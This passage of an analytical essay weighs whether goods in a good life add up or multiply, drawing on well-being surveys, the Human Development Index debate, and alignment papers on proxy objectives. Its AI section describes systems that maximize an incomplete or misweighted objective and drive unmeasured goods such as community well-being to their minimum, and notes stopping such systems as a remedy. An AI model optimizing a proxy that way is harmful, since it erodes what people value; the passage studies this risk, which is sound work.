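Even a large interaction would not show that two goods are worth more together. Healthy pupils may get more pleasure from an hour of sport than unhealthy ones. Health and leisure would then interact in a survey even if well-being were just the sum of pleasure, as hedonism holds. Influence can also run from the whole to the parts, because a cheerful person tends to rate everything highly, including their job and their life. These surveys questioned each person only once, so they can't separate these possibilities.

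Larger samples would at least measure small interactions more precisely. The Global Flourishing Study is following more than 200,000 people in over 20 countries, with questions about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Its main flourishing score is an average of the answers, which assumes without testing that each area contributes independently of the others. But the study questions the same people repeatedly, so researchers could use its data to test whether a gain in one area is followed by a larger rise in life satisfaction when the other areas are already going well.

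### Balanced needs

Researchers have studied balance most directly in work on self-determination theory, which holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (the sense that one's actions are one's own), competence, and relatedness (connection with others). In 2006, the psychologists Kennon Sheldon and Christopher Niemiec found that how evenly these needs were satisfied predicted well-being beyond the separate effects of each need, including in studies that followed people over time. Dysvik, Kuvaas and Gagné (2013), in *An investigation of the unique, synergistic, and balanced relationships*, report that the effect was small, explaining between 1 and 3 per cent of the variation in well-being.

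Sheldon and Niemiec measured balance by adding up the absolute differences between each pair of need scores. A smaller total means better balance. Someone who scores 5, 4 and 3 has differences of 1, 1 and 2, which add up to 4. With three needs, the total is always twice the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so the middle score doesn't affect it. Someone who scores 5, 5 and 1 therefore counts as just as unbalanced as someone who scores 5, 1 and 1, though most people would probably say that the first has one problem and the second has two.

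Balance scores also depend on how well the needs are satisfied overall. On a scale from 1 to 5, a person whose three scores average 4.5 can't score below 3.5 on any of them, so the gap between the highest and lowest is at most 1.5. A person who averages 3 can have a gap of 4. People with highly satisfied needs must therefore be fairly balanced, and balance will tend to go with well-being even if only the level of satisfaction affects well-being.

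Dysvik and colleagues found this pattern in two surveys of Norwegian employees, 1,254 people in all. The surveys measured intrinsic motivation, which is doing a job because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Balance correlated with motivation at 0.15 and 0.17. But once the researchers accounted for the levels of the three needs, balance did not predict motivation in the first survey, and in the second, more balanced employees were slightly less motivated. The researchers regard the second result as a statistical artefact that prevented a proper test. In that survey, they also measured autonomy with a different questionnaire from the other two needs. A score of 4 on both questionnaires may not represent equal satisfaction, so it is unclear what the balance score measured.

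A single survey might miss changes from day to day, so for *The sum is larger than its parts*, Kratsiotis, Rivkin and colleagues (2025) questioned 85 British employees several times a day over ten working days. This gave them 572 daily records. On days when an employee's needs were more balanced, the employee reported more positive feelings at the end of work, even after the researchers accounted for each need separately. The three needs alone explained 25.2 per cent of the variation in positive feelings, and adding balance raised this to 25.5 per cent. For how alive and energetic people felt in the evening, the share rose from 31.9 to 33.4 per cent.

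The effect looks larger when expressed as a trade-off between needs than these percentages suggest. The coefficient on balance was 0.085 for positive feelings, measured on a five-point scale. Raising the least satisfied need by one point improves the balance score by 2, if that need remains the least satisfied, and raising the most satisfied need by one point lowers the score by 2. Taken at face value, the first change adds 0.17 points to positive feelings through balance, and the second subtracts 0.17. If the three needs otherwise matter equally, raising the least satisfied need therefore improves positive feelings by 0.34 points more than raising the most satisfied one.

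Like Kauppinen's penalty for imbalance, this one could in principle mean that a gain in one need leaves a person worse off. Kratsiotis and colleagues discuss an employee whose autonomy falls slightly to match her lower competence and relatedness. Her needs would be better balanced but less satisfied overall, so they recommend working on the least satisfied need instead.

Diminishing returns could produce the same result without any separate effect of balance. Relatedness was on average the least satisfied need in this study, and across days the balance score rose and fell with relatedness but hardly with autonomy or competence. If an improvement in relatedness helps most when relatedness is low, a regression that fits a straight line to each need misses this curve, and the balance score can capture it instead. Satisfying the needs evenly would then still be better than satisfying them unevenly,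 as with the square-root function, but satisfying one need would not make the others matter more.

Because psychologists have criticized scores built from differences, Kratsiotis and colleagues also sorted the days into five profiles. In four of them, the needs were satisfied about equally, though the overall level varied from profile to profile. In the fifth, relatedness was less satisfied than the other needs. The researchers conclude that this analysis supports a separate contribution from balance. However, it can't show whether that contribution comes from balance itself or from diminishing returns to relatedness.

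### Needs that depend on one another

In both surveys by Dysvik and colleagues, competence went with higher motivation only among employees with a lot of autonomy. Autonomy and relatedness, by contrast, each predicted motivation when the researchers held the other needs constant. Besides the interaction between competence and autonomy, two others appeared in the first survey but not in the second, and an interaction among all three needs appeared in neither survey.

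Being good at a job plausibly makes it more interesting only if the worker has some say in how to do it. But this is an interaction between causes of motivation, and we can't infer from it how much the motivation is worth in a life.

In an experiment reported in *Manipulating autonomy, competence, and relatedness support in a game‐learning context*, Sheldon and Filak (2008) varied support for each need independently while people learned a game. Support for competence and relatedness improved most outcomes, which included mood, motivation and performance. According to Dysvik and colleagues, the needs had no interactive effects on intrinsic motivation, so supporting one added about as much whether or not the others were supported. This is the strongest evidence for the additive view among these studies, because random assignment rules out the possibility that happier people report more of everything.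 But the experiment covers only one short activity, and a need that makes little difference for an afternoon may matter greatly over a decade.

Sheldon and Filak also compared these groups with a neutral one, and found that frustrating a need had a larger effect than supporting it. We would expect this if returns diminish, since the step from frustrated to neutral would matter more than the step from neutral to supported. But the two steps may not have been equally large, because it is easier to make someone feel incompetent in a few minutes than unusually capable.

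More recently, Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Are Basic Psychological Needs Necessary?*, tested a stronger claim, that employees can't do well unless each need is satisfied to some degree. They used surveys of 550 people in Germany and 417 in Britain and the United States, and applied necessary condition analysis, which tests whether some combinations never occur, such as high life satisfaction with very low autonomy. Ordinary regression instead estimates how much an outcome rises on average when a need is better satisfied. The results generally supported the claim for all three needs, most clearly when the outcome was intrinsic motivation or vigour at work.

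A need can be necessary in this sense even if other needs can substitute for it. Suppose life satisfaction is the plain average of three needs, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The needs are perfect substitutes up to the limits of their scales, but someone with no autonomy can score at most 6.7, and nobody can reach 8 without at least 4 points on every need. The method could distinguish a plain average from the minimum form only if the missing combinations went well beyond those that an average already excludes. Autonomy, competence and relatedness also tend to occur together, so some combinations may be missing just because few people have one need badly frustrated and the others fully satisfied.

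### The full life and the empty life

The psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that people can seek happiness through pleasure, engagement (absorption in what they are doing) and meaning. He called a life that includes all three a full life. In *Orientations to happiness and life satisfaction*, Peterson, Park and Seligman (2005) asked 845 adults in internet surveys how much they pursued each one. All three predicted life satisfaction, and people who were low on all three, which the researchers called the empty life, were especially dissatisfied.

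Schueller and Seligman (2010) write that none of the three pathways (pleasure, engagement and meaning) is sufficient or redundant, and that people with all three are the most satisfied. They take this as support for the idea of the full life. But people with all three would also be the most satisfied if the effects of the pathways simply added up.

The finding about the empty life may even count against complementarity. Suppose that on some scale, people with none of the three pathways score 10, people with one score 20, people with two score 23 and people with all three score 25. The full life is the best and the empty life is far below the others, but each pathway adds less when the others are present, so they partly replace each other. If they were complements, the full life would stand out as especially good. An especially bad empty life suggests that having at least one pathway matters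 most.

A later study, *Three Ways to Be Happy* (Vella-Brodrick, Park and Peterson, 2009), surveyed 12,622 adults in the United States and 332 in Australia. Orientations to pleasure, engagement and meaning all generally predicted well-being, but pleasure did so less strongly than the other two. These results compare how strongly each orientation predicts well-being but don't show how the three combine. All these surveys also measured what people pursue rather than what they get, and a person can look for meaning for years without finding any.

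### What people say they want

Researchers have also asked people what kind of life they would choose. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption that people want as much of every good thing as possible. In two studies, with 2,392 and 6,239 participants, they asked people to choose their ideal level of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, longevity and intelligence.

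Many people chose less than the maximum. According to Medical Xpress (2018), people on average wanted to live to 90. Even with a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median choice was only 120 years. The median ideal IQ was about 130. Participants from cultures the researchers call holistic, which emphasize contradiction, change and context, chose lower levels for themselves than other participants did, but the two groups did not differ in this way in their ideals for society.

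Diminishing returns can't explain these answers on their own, because an extra year that takes nothing away is worth having however little it adds. Someone who stops at 120 must think that further years would add nothing, do harm, or take away from something else. The last explanation seems the most likely. For example, a person might expect to outlive their friends, even though the question only mentioned youth. A similar belief about causes might lead someone to choose less than complete happiness, if they think that a person who is never sad can't love anyone deeply.

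Each question also covered only one good. To find out how goods combine, we would need to know whether people choose a different level of pleasure when they expect more freedom or better health. Some people may have answered modestly, since asking for an IQ of 200 can seem greedy.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people to rate descriptions of whole lives, with the details varied at random. *Using a Factorial Survey to Estimate the Relative Importance of Well-Being Dimensions* analyses ratings from 800 older people in Flanders, given on an 11-point satisfaction scale. Raising the income in a description from €1,500 to €2,700 raised the rating by 1.09 points, but incomes above that added little more. For health, the largest gain came from reducing moderately severe problems to non-severe ones. Reducing severe problems to moderately severe ones, or removing non-severe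 problems, added less.

The descriptions varied health and income independently, so these results don't depend on the fact that healthy people tend to be richer. The pattern for income is a familiar case of diminishing returns to something that is only a means. The pattern for health resembles a curve on which returns rise at first and fall later, or a minimum level without a sharp cutoff. But the step from "moderately severe" to "non-severe" may be a larger improvement in health than the other two steps. To find out, we would need a separate measure of how much health each label represents, as with friendship ratings.

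In the economics paper *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin and colleagues (2014) asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that offered different amounts of various aspects of well-being. They used these choices to estimate how much people value a small increase in each aspect compared with a small increase in the others. The estimates were especially high for family, health, security, values and freedom, along with happiness and life satisfaction.

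Studying people's choices avoids the assumption that a single rating captures everything they care about. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* cites experiments in which people chose options other than the ones they expected to make them happiest. It also notes that income predicts life satisfaction but not how happy people feel. A formula that fits life satisfaction may therefore not fit feelings, and neither measure necessarily matches what people would choose. Supporters of life satisfaction as the only measure can reply that people who rate their lives have already taken everything else into account. As *A multidimensional understanding of prosperity and well-being at country level* points out, this assumes that the rating accurately reflects the person's own assessment. People who choose a worthwhile but less happy life could also be mistaken about what is good for them,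 or choosing for the sake of others.

The estimates from these choices are trade-off rates for small changes, averaged over people who start from different positions, so Ana and Ben could both accept them. If people would give up two units of pleasure for one of friendship, Ana can say that friendship always weighs twice as much, and Ben can say that most people currently have more pleasure than friendship. To decide between them, researchers would have to compare people who have a lot of friendship and little pleasure with people in the opposite position. Ben would expect each group to choose more of the good it lacks, though a difference in what the groups value could also explain that result.

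## What happens when an AI maximizes an incomplete or wrongly weighted list of goods

Surveys and experiments have not settled how the parts of a good life combine. Anyone who writes an objective for an AI system to maximize will therefore probably get something wrong, by leaving out a component of well-being, misjudging the weights or choosing the wrong formula for combining the components. How much harm the mistake does depends on how goods actually combine and on how far the system can change the world to meet its objective.

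In the best-known warning about omissions, *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits the details of human values. He would welcome strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he expects a future without that inheritance to be dull. A mind with nearly every human value except boredom might replay one highly optimized experience forever. A mind that valued only the feeling of discovery might produce that feeling without discovering anything. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether this is possible. He concludes that losing any one of several dimensions of value would make the future worthless, though this is not true of every dimension.

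Whether omitting one good would destroy almost all of a future's value depends on how the goods combine, as well as on which goods are on the list. Suppose a future contains 10 units of each of five goods. Removing one good eliminates a fifth of the value if the goods are added with equal weights, and all of it if they are multiplied. Discoveries that nobody enjoys are worthless only if discovery needs enjoyment to have value, as a radical hybrid theorist would say. A single experience repeated endlessly is nearly worthless only if repetition adds very little value. Someone who adds up the goods can agree that each omission is a loss without agreeing that it destroys almost everything.

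Omitting a good can also do harm when the goods don't depend on each other, because a maximizer may take resources from whatever its objective leaves out.

### When the objective leaves a good out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this second kind of harm in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world consists of amounts of several attributes that a designer cares about. More of any attribute is better, but each one uses limited resources and has a lowest possible level. The designer can't list all the attributes, so the AI system maximizes a proxy that rises with some of them and ignores the rest.

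Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute it counts. That would improve its score, so the state would not be final.

The theorem holds however the attributes combine, but the harm from omitting one depends on how they combine. In the ten-hour example, a system that counts only *x* spends all ten hours on *x*. That is the best division if true value is 0.6*x* + 0.4*y*, but it yields zero value under the product form. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that driving the omitted attributes to their minimum may be optimal.

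The theorem also assumes that reducing an omitted attribute always frees resources for something the system counts. That assumption can fail when goods promote each other. In the earlier example of Felicity, a system that spent all ten hours on her success would still leave her with 6⅔ units of friendship. But this gives friendship little protection, because the system would have no reason to preserve friendship if it found a better way to produce success.

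The paper's main example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the plain sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

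The system starts from a ranking with plenty of diversity and community well-being. Suppose that these two omitted attributes start at 7 each, and the two counted attributes at 1 each:

| Each counted attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does good until all four attributes are equal, and then does harm. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by only 0.14 while the omitted attributes lose a combined 2 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also tried every other pair of attributes as the proxy, and true value eventually fell below its starting level each time.

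The designer in this example simply adds up the attributes, so the harm doesn't depend on complementarity. It arises because each further unit of an attribute takes more resources than the one before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show in a more general result, their Proposition 1, that diminishing returns have a similar effect. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the value that a little more of it adds, divided by the resources it takes. They assume that the attributes contribute separately to both value and resource use, and that a further unit of any attribute always takes at least some fixed amount of resources. They also assume that an attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually falls towards zero.

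Under these conditions, the system gains less and less from the resources it moves to the counted attributes, while taking the same resources from an omitted attribute always reduces true value by at least as much as before. If that attribute can fall far enough, true value eventually drops below any given level. True value never falls that far in the recommender example. Because the constraint uses squares, a negative amount of diversity would also use up resources, so the system stops reducing diversity at zero.

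### Whether the result is worse than doing nothing

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but thinks the general result does not properly explain when a proxy does harm. In his example, total value is the sum of happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), neither of which can be negative. Each further unit of a good doubles the resources it requires, and the resources used, 2^*x* + 2^*y*, can't exceed 20. The best possible outcome is about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. A system that maximizes only happiness produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty.

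If the world starts at (3, 3), the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so optimizing the incomplete proxy is better than doing nothing. The damage is limited because beauty can't fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, the system would take it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to only 4.32, and the total would be about −5.7. The general result guarantees harm only when the omitted good can fall low enough, as in this last case.

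The general result also doesn't cover any value function with a floor. Neth considers an S-shaped function that maps *x* + *y* to a value between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the ranking of states, and maximizing happiness alone still takes the world from (3, 3) to a worse state, but the result no longer applies.

Neth therefore proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state contains more than the minimum of at least one omitted attribute. The system then can't reach a best state, because it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. *Actual Balance*, which is stronger, holds if some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. The system then eventually leaves the world worse than if it had done nothing. In Neth's example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world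 starts, while Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2). Both conditions depend only on how states rank, so rescaling value does not affect them.

Neth compares Minimal Balance to an ideal of a well-rounded world, but someone can satisfy Minimal Balance without valuing balance. In his example, the two goods are perfect substitutes, and a mix is best only because costs rise.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming that the proxy does harm, so most of the argument has to go into showing that Actual Balance holds. Knowing how goods combine helps to show this. Suppose a system counts only *x* in the ten-hour example and can produce ten units of it. On the product form, any life that contains some of both goods satisfies Actual Balance, because a life that lacks either good is worth nothing. On the square-root form with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a life with five units of each good satisfies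 it, but a life with only three of each doesn't, because ten units of *x* alone are better. On the linear form with the same weights, even a life with five of each doesn't satisfy it.

These results describe the state the system eventually reaches, not how quickly it gets there, so people may have time to intervene. Besides building a preference for balance into the objective, designers could stop the system or change what it counts. In the recommender example, they should stop it when all four attributes reach 5. They could instead require it to leave diversity and community well-being unchanged, but it would then achieve nothing, because those two attributes already use almost all the resources.

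Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as the world changes. At the start of the recommender example, revenue and engagement have seven times the sensitivity of diversity and well-being, so it makes sense to count only the first two until all four sensitivities are equal. They prove that, under further assumptions, a system can converge on the best feasible state if it trades off only the most and least sensitive attributes at each stage and leaves the others unchanged.

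Neth objects that this requires designers to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those they left out because they couldn't measure them. He suggests that designers who can only tell whether things are getting better or worse could stop the system when things get worse. But harm may appear late or have some other cause, and the system would have to let people switch it off.

### Counting every good at the wrong rates

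An objective can also include all the right goods but trade them off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, assume training guarantees that a system's objective rises with every attribute people value, but not that it trades them off at the right rates. If the feasible set is bounded, such a system at least ends up on the frontier, where increasing one attribute requires reducing another.

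However, Cross and colleagues prove that for any point on the frontier, there is an objective that counts every attribute and ranks that point above all others. Maximizing the worst of these objectives therefore leads to the point on the frontier that people value least. Suppose people value 2*a* + *b* but a system maximizes *a* + 2*b*. With ten units to divide between the two goods, it produces ten units of *b*, which are worth 10 to people, when ten units of *a* would have been worth 20. Similarly, a system that runs a restaurant could have an objective that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, but maximize it by serving as many cheap meals as possible and sacrificing satisfaction completely.

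How bad the worst point on the frontier is depends on how goods combine. In the ten-hour example, every way of using all ten hours is on the frontier. If true value is linear with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the worst division is (0, 10), which is still worth two-thirds as much as the best. If true value is a product, (0, 10) and (10, 0) are both worth nothing. An objective that counts every good can lead to the worst state in the whole feasible set only if that state is on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural.

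The theorem proves that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. To estimate that likelihood, we would need a probability distribution over the objectives training could produce. Treating simpler objectives as more likely doesn't settle the distribution, because simplicity depends on the language we use to describe an objective. Cross and colleagues point out that the right choice of language can make a given objective as probable or improbable as one likes. Still, a harmful objective can be simple, such as a linear function with exactly the right weights when true value is a product.

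### What a wrong weight or a wrong shape costs

We can compare these mistakes in the ten-hour example. In every formula below, doubling the amounts of both goods doubles the value of a life. A loss of 31 per cent is therefore as bad as wasting 3.1 of the ten hours and dividing the rest optimally, so the percentages don't depend on the scale of well-being.

Suppose first that the system has the right shape but reverses the weights. It uses 0.6 for *x* and 0.4 for *y*, when the true weights are 0.4 and 0.6:

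| Shape | System's choice | Best choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 33% |
| Square-root | (6.9, 3.1) | (3.1, 6.9) | 15% |
| Product | (6, 4) | (4, 6) | 8% |
| Minimum | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 0% |

When the errors in the weights are moderate, the loss shrinks as the goods become harder to substitute, because the system's choice depends less on the weights. Large errors can reverse this. Suppose that true value is a product with equal weights and the system gives *x* a weight of 0.99. It then chooses (9.9, 0.1) and loses 80 per cent of the value. Under a linear form with equal true weights, it would lose nothing. Leaving a good out is the extreme case of giving it too little weight. The minimum form protects against wrong weights only when the weights don't affect the system's choice. If they set the proportion in which a life needs the two goods, reversing them loses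 33 per cent, as much as under the linear form.

Now suppose the system has the right weights, 0.6 for *x* and 0.4 for *y*, but the wrong shape. The columns show what it chooses if it assumes each shape, and the rows show what it loses if the true shape is different. In the last row, extremes are best and the two goods count equally.

| True value | Linear: (10, 0) | Square-root: (6.9, 3.1) | Product: (6, 4) | Minimum: (5, 5) |
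|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0% | 10% | 13% | 17% |
| Square-root | 31% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Product | 100% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Minimum | 100% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| √(*x*² + *y*²) | 0% | 24% | 28% | 29% |

The corner loses everything if the truth is a product or a minimum, while the mix (6, 4) never loses more than 28 per cent. Someone who has no idea which shape is right therefore has a reason to choose a mix. But a mix loses some value if goods simply add, so a person who is fairly sure that they do shouldn't give up most of the benefit of specializing. Suppose they are 90 per cent confident in the linear form and 10 per cent confident in the product form. If they average the two formulas' values, weighted by their confidence in each, the best division is about (9.35, 0.65), or roughly forty minutes on *y*. This assumes that both formulas assign the same value to lives with equal amounts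 of the two goods, and another way of comparing them could give a different answer.

### When the objective is close to the truth everywhere

Not every error in an objective is disastrous. If the objective's score for every feasible state is within some small amount ε of its true value, the objective undervalues the best state by at most ε and overvalues the chosen state by at most ε. The chosen state can therefore be worse than the best one by at most 2ε. This is why the tiny error in linear weights described earlier barely lowered the score, even though it moved all ten hours from one good to the other.

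The condition is demanding because it must hold for every state the system could bring about. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the linear and product forms differ by at most 0.1 for every division of the ten hours from (4, 6) to (6, 4). A designer who checked only fairly balanced lives could reasonably conclude that the linear form was accurate. But a system that maximized it would choose (10, 0), where the linear form gives 6 and the product form gives 0.

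An objective can also be accurate in almost every state and still lead to the worst one. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where two trains can each go straight or turn. People assign values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to the three safe settings, and 0 to the one where the trains crash. A system that agrees about the safe settings but gives the crash a value of 1 will choose the crash. The researchers prove a similar result for a continuous range of states. However small the tolerated error, and however small the allowed probability that a randomly sampled state exceeds it, some objective stays within both limits and still leads to the worst state. Their construction adds a very thin spike of value at the worst state, and they don't consider such an objective natural. The linear form in the previous paragraph is a more ordinary case, since it fails on extreme lives by extending a simple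 pattern too far.

### The value of the future as a product

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill similarly suggest that the value of the whole future may be a product of fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so a single serious flaw could remove most of it. A world of happy, free clones or a diverse world of happy engineered drones might fall far short of the ideal. In one of their examples, five factors score at least 0.87 out of 1 and a sixth scores 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021.

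In what they call a toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible, has a value of about 0.48. A future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, or about 7 per cent of the best feasible.

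Complementarity among the goods is not enough by itself to produce such low values. The next table keeps the same five random factors but changes the rule that combines them. Its last column gives the share of futures that Moorhouse and MacAskill would call mostly great, meaning those at least half as good as the future at the 99.9th percentile.

| Rule | Average value | 99.9th percentile | Share mostly great |
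|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Fifth root of the product | 0.40 | 0.86 | 41% |
| Smallest factor | 0.17 | 0.75 | 10% |
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

The product and its fifth root rank all futures in the same order, but they give very different counts of mostly great futures. The fifth root is the product form from the ten-hour example, with five equal weights. Even scoring a future by its smallest factor, which allows no substitution, gives a less pessimistic result than the plain product.

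The product and its fifth root imply different judgements about gambles, because Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define how much better one future is than another. Suppose all five factors are at half their maximum. Under the product rule, that future is only as good as a 1 in 32 chance of a perfect future with extinction otherwise. Under the fifth-root rule, it is as good as a 1 in 2 chance. Someone could think that every factor is essential and still find the product rule's judgement far too pessimistic.

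The assumption that the factors are independent is also questionable, since a society wise enough to get one factor right is probably more likely to get others right. If all five factors always had the same level, about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great under the product rule. The result also depends on the number of factors. Dividing one factor into two independent ones halves the average value, and there is no obvious way to decide whether, say, autonomy and diversity are one factor or two.

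Moorhouse and MacAskill support the multiplicative model with two analogies. Personal wealth is very unevenly distributed, as it would be if several causes multiplied together to produce it. And a person whose life is excellent except for chronic pain or severe depression may be closer in well-being to the median than to the people with the best lives. But the first analogy is about what causes wealth, not how components of value combine. The second is also compatible with an additive model, because severe pain could subtract a great deal. The multiplicative model is more convincing under total utilitarianism, where a future's value is the number of lives multiplied by their average well-being.

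Moorhouse and MacAskill have a separate argument that doesn't require goods to multiply. If value increases in proportion to the resources used well, the best future devotes almost all resources to whatever produces the most value per unit. They think the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all the others. In the ten-hour example, putting every hour into the wrong good under the linear form lost only 33 per cent of the value, because that good was two-thirds as valuable as the other. If it were a thousandth as valuable, the loss would be 99.9 per cent. Mistakes can therefore be severe even on an additive view.

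These assumptions affect practical priorities. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives an example in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and a future without catastrophe would be 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing the risk would then add 2 per cent of the best future's value, while making a future without catastrophe as good as possible would add 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. If the future's value were instead the plain average of the five factors in the toy model, a future without catastrophe would on average be about 58 per cent as good as the best feasible one, and making it as good as possible would add about three times as much as removing the risk.

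## Scores and training rewards that penalize imbalance

Anyone who reduces several scores to a single number has to decide how far a good score can make up for a bad one. Suppose one person scores 60 out of 100 in each of three parts of life, and another scores 90, 90 and 20:

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 90, 90, 20 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 20 |

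The arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by three, and the geometric mean is the cube root of their product. These are the linear and product forms with equal weights, so Ana would rank the uneven life first and Ben would rank the even one first. If the lowest score in the uneven life drops from 20 to 19, raising one of the 90s by one point keeps the arithmetic mean the same. Keeping the geometric mean the same takes a rise of about 4.7 points, and no rise in the 90s can restore the minimum.

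### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income per head. UNDP converts each into an index that is 0 at a chosen minimum and 1 at a chosen maximum, using the logarithm of income. It took the arithmetic mean of the three indices until 2010, when it switched to the geometric mean.

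Klugman and Kovacevic (2011) explain the change in *Measuring Wellbeing*, drawing on a longer review of the index's critics in *The HDI 2010* by Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi (2011). Under the arithmetic mean, health had the same priority relative to schooling however much of either a country had. Klugman and Kovacevic think people can partly make up for lacking one capability with another, as when a blind person learns Braille, but need a basic level of each to benefit from the rest. Education is of little use to someone who is starving. The starvation example is about what people can do with an education, so it supports complementarity in an index of capabilities better than in a welfare function.

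They also give a technical reason for using the geometric mean. Multiplying one index by ten leaves the ranking of countries unchanged, whereas it would give that index ten times the weight in an arithmetic mean. But the geometric mean is sensitive to the choice of minimum, since a country at the minimum on any index scores zero overall.

Using a geometric rather than an arithmetic mean often makes little difference to a country's score. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) uses the example of Benin, which has indices of 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean is 0.515 and the arithmetic mean would be 0.525. That difference of 0.010 is still ten times the 0.001 rise in the global index in 2025 reported in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026).

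Benin's education index is an arithmetic mean of 0.578 for the schooling that children can expect and 0.213 for the schooling that adults have had. UNDP treats these two as perfect substitutes because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but want to get every child into school. Using a geometric mean instead would lower Benin's overall score to 0.495, so this choice affects its score twice as much as the one that caused the controversy.

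The controversy was about trade-off rates. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2011) calculated how much extra annual income per head would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy in the index. In Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, it was $0.51. A policy that raised average annual income there by 52 cents and shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised the country's score. In the richest countries, the figure was about $9,000.

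We can derive these figures from the formula. In 2010 the minimum was 20 years for life expectancy *L* and $163 for income *Y*. Under the geometric mean, the income that makes up for a small loss of life expectancy, per year lost, is

Y · ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

Under the arithmetic mean with the same minimums and maximums, it is always about 10 per cent of income. Here are the results for three imaginary countries:

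| Income per head | Life expectancy | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 50 | $21 | $1.36 |
| $2,000 | 60 | $206 | $125 |
| $20,000 | 75 | $2,060 | $1,750 |

The geometric mean gives most weight to whichever index is lowest. In a country whose income is barely above the minimum, the lowest index is income, so a few extra cents raise the score more than an extra year of life does. Ravallion found that switching to the geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. A year of life was worth over 17,000 times as much in the richest country as in the poorest, although incomes differed only by a factor of 460. Under the arithmetic mean, the value of a year of life would have differed by the same factor as income.

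Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, replied in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic should give health more priority than before, which the arithmetic mean rules out. He also argued that the index measures capabilities and is not a utility function, so the 17,000 figure shows only that extra income does far more for capabilities in poor countries than in rich ones and does not measure the value of a life.

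Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, objected that Rodríguez couldn't criticize the old index for assuming perfect substitution and also dismiss the trade-offs as irrelevant. This seems right, because perfect substitution is a claim about trade-offs. Even an index of capabilities should not count a year of life expectancy as a fair exchange for 51 cents. But Ravallion's example is weaker evidence against complementarity in general, since the 51-cent figure is so low mainly because Zimbabwe's income was close to a minimum that UNDP had chosen.

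The economist Sudhir Anand raised a related objection, that an extra year of life expectancy now added more to the index in a rich, educated country than in a poor one. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, replied that anyone would rather live an extra year in good conditions than in bad ones. He thinks priority for poor countries belongs in a separate step, when we combine countries' scores into a judgement about the world. An extra year of life in Zimbabwe could then add less to Zimbabwe's score than an extra year in Italy adds to Italy's, but count for more in that judgement.

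Fleurbaey accepts that the minimums need a better defence. He argues that zero in a geometric mean should mark a situation so catastrophic that nothing else matters. Zero years of formal schooling is not that catastrophic, since people also learn from their families and can live rich lives without being able to read. He suggests adding a constant to everyone's years of schooling to reflect this.

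Country rankings don't settle the dispute. According to *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index*, the rival formulas rank countries in largely the same order, presumably because countries that do well in one respect tend to do well in the others. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that an alternative Ravallion favoured has more sensible trade-offs than the official index but produces less sensible rankings. So a formula can rank countries plausibly even if its trade-off rates are hard to accept.

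### A benchmark for flourishing

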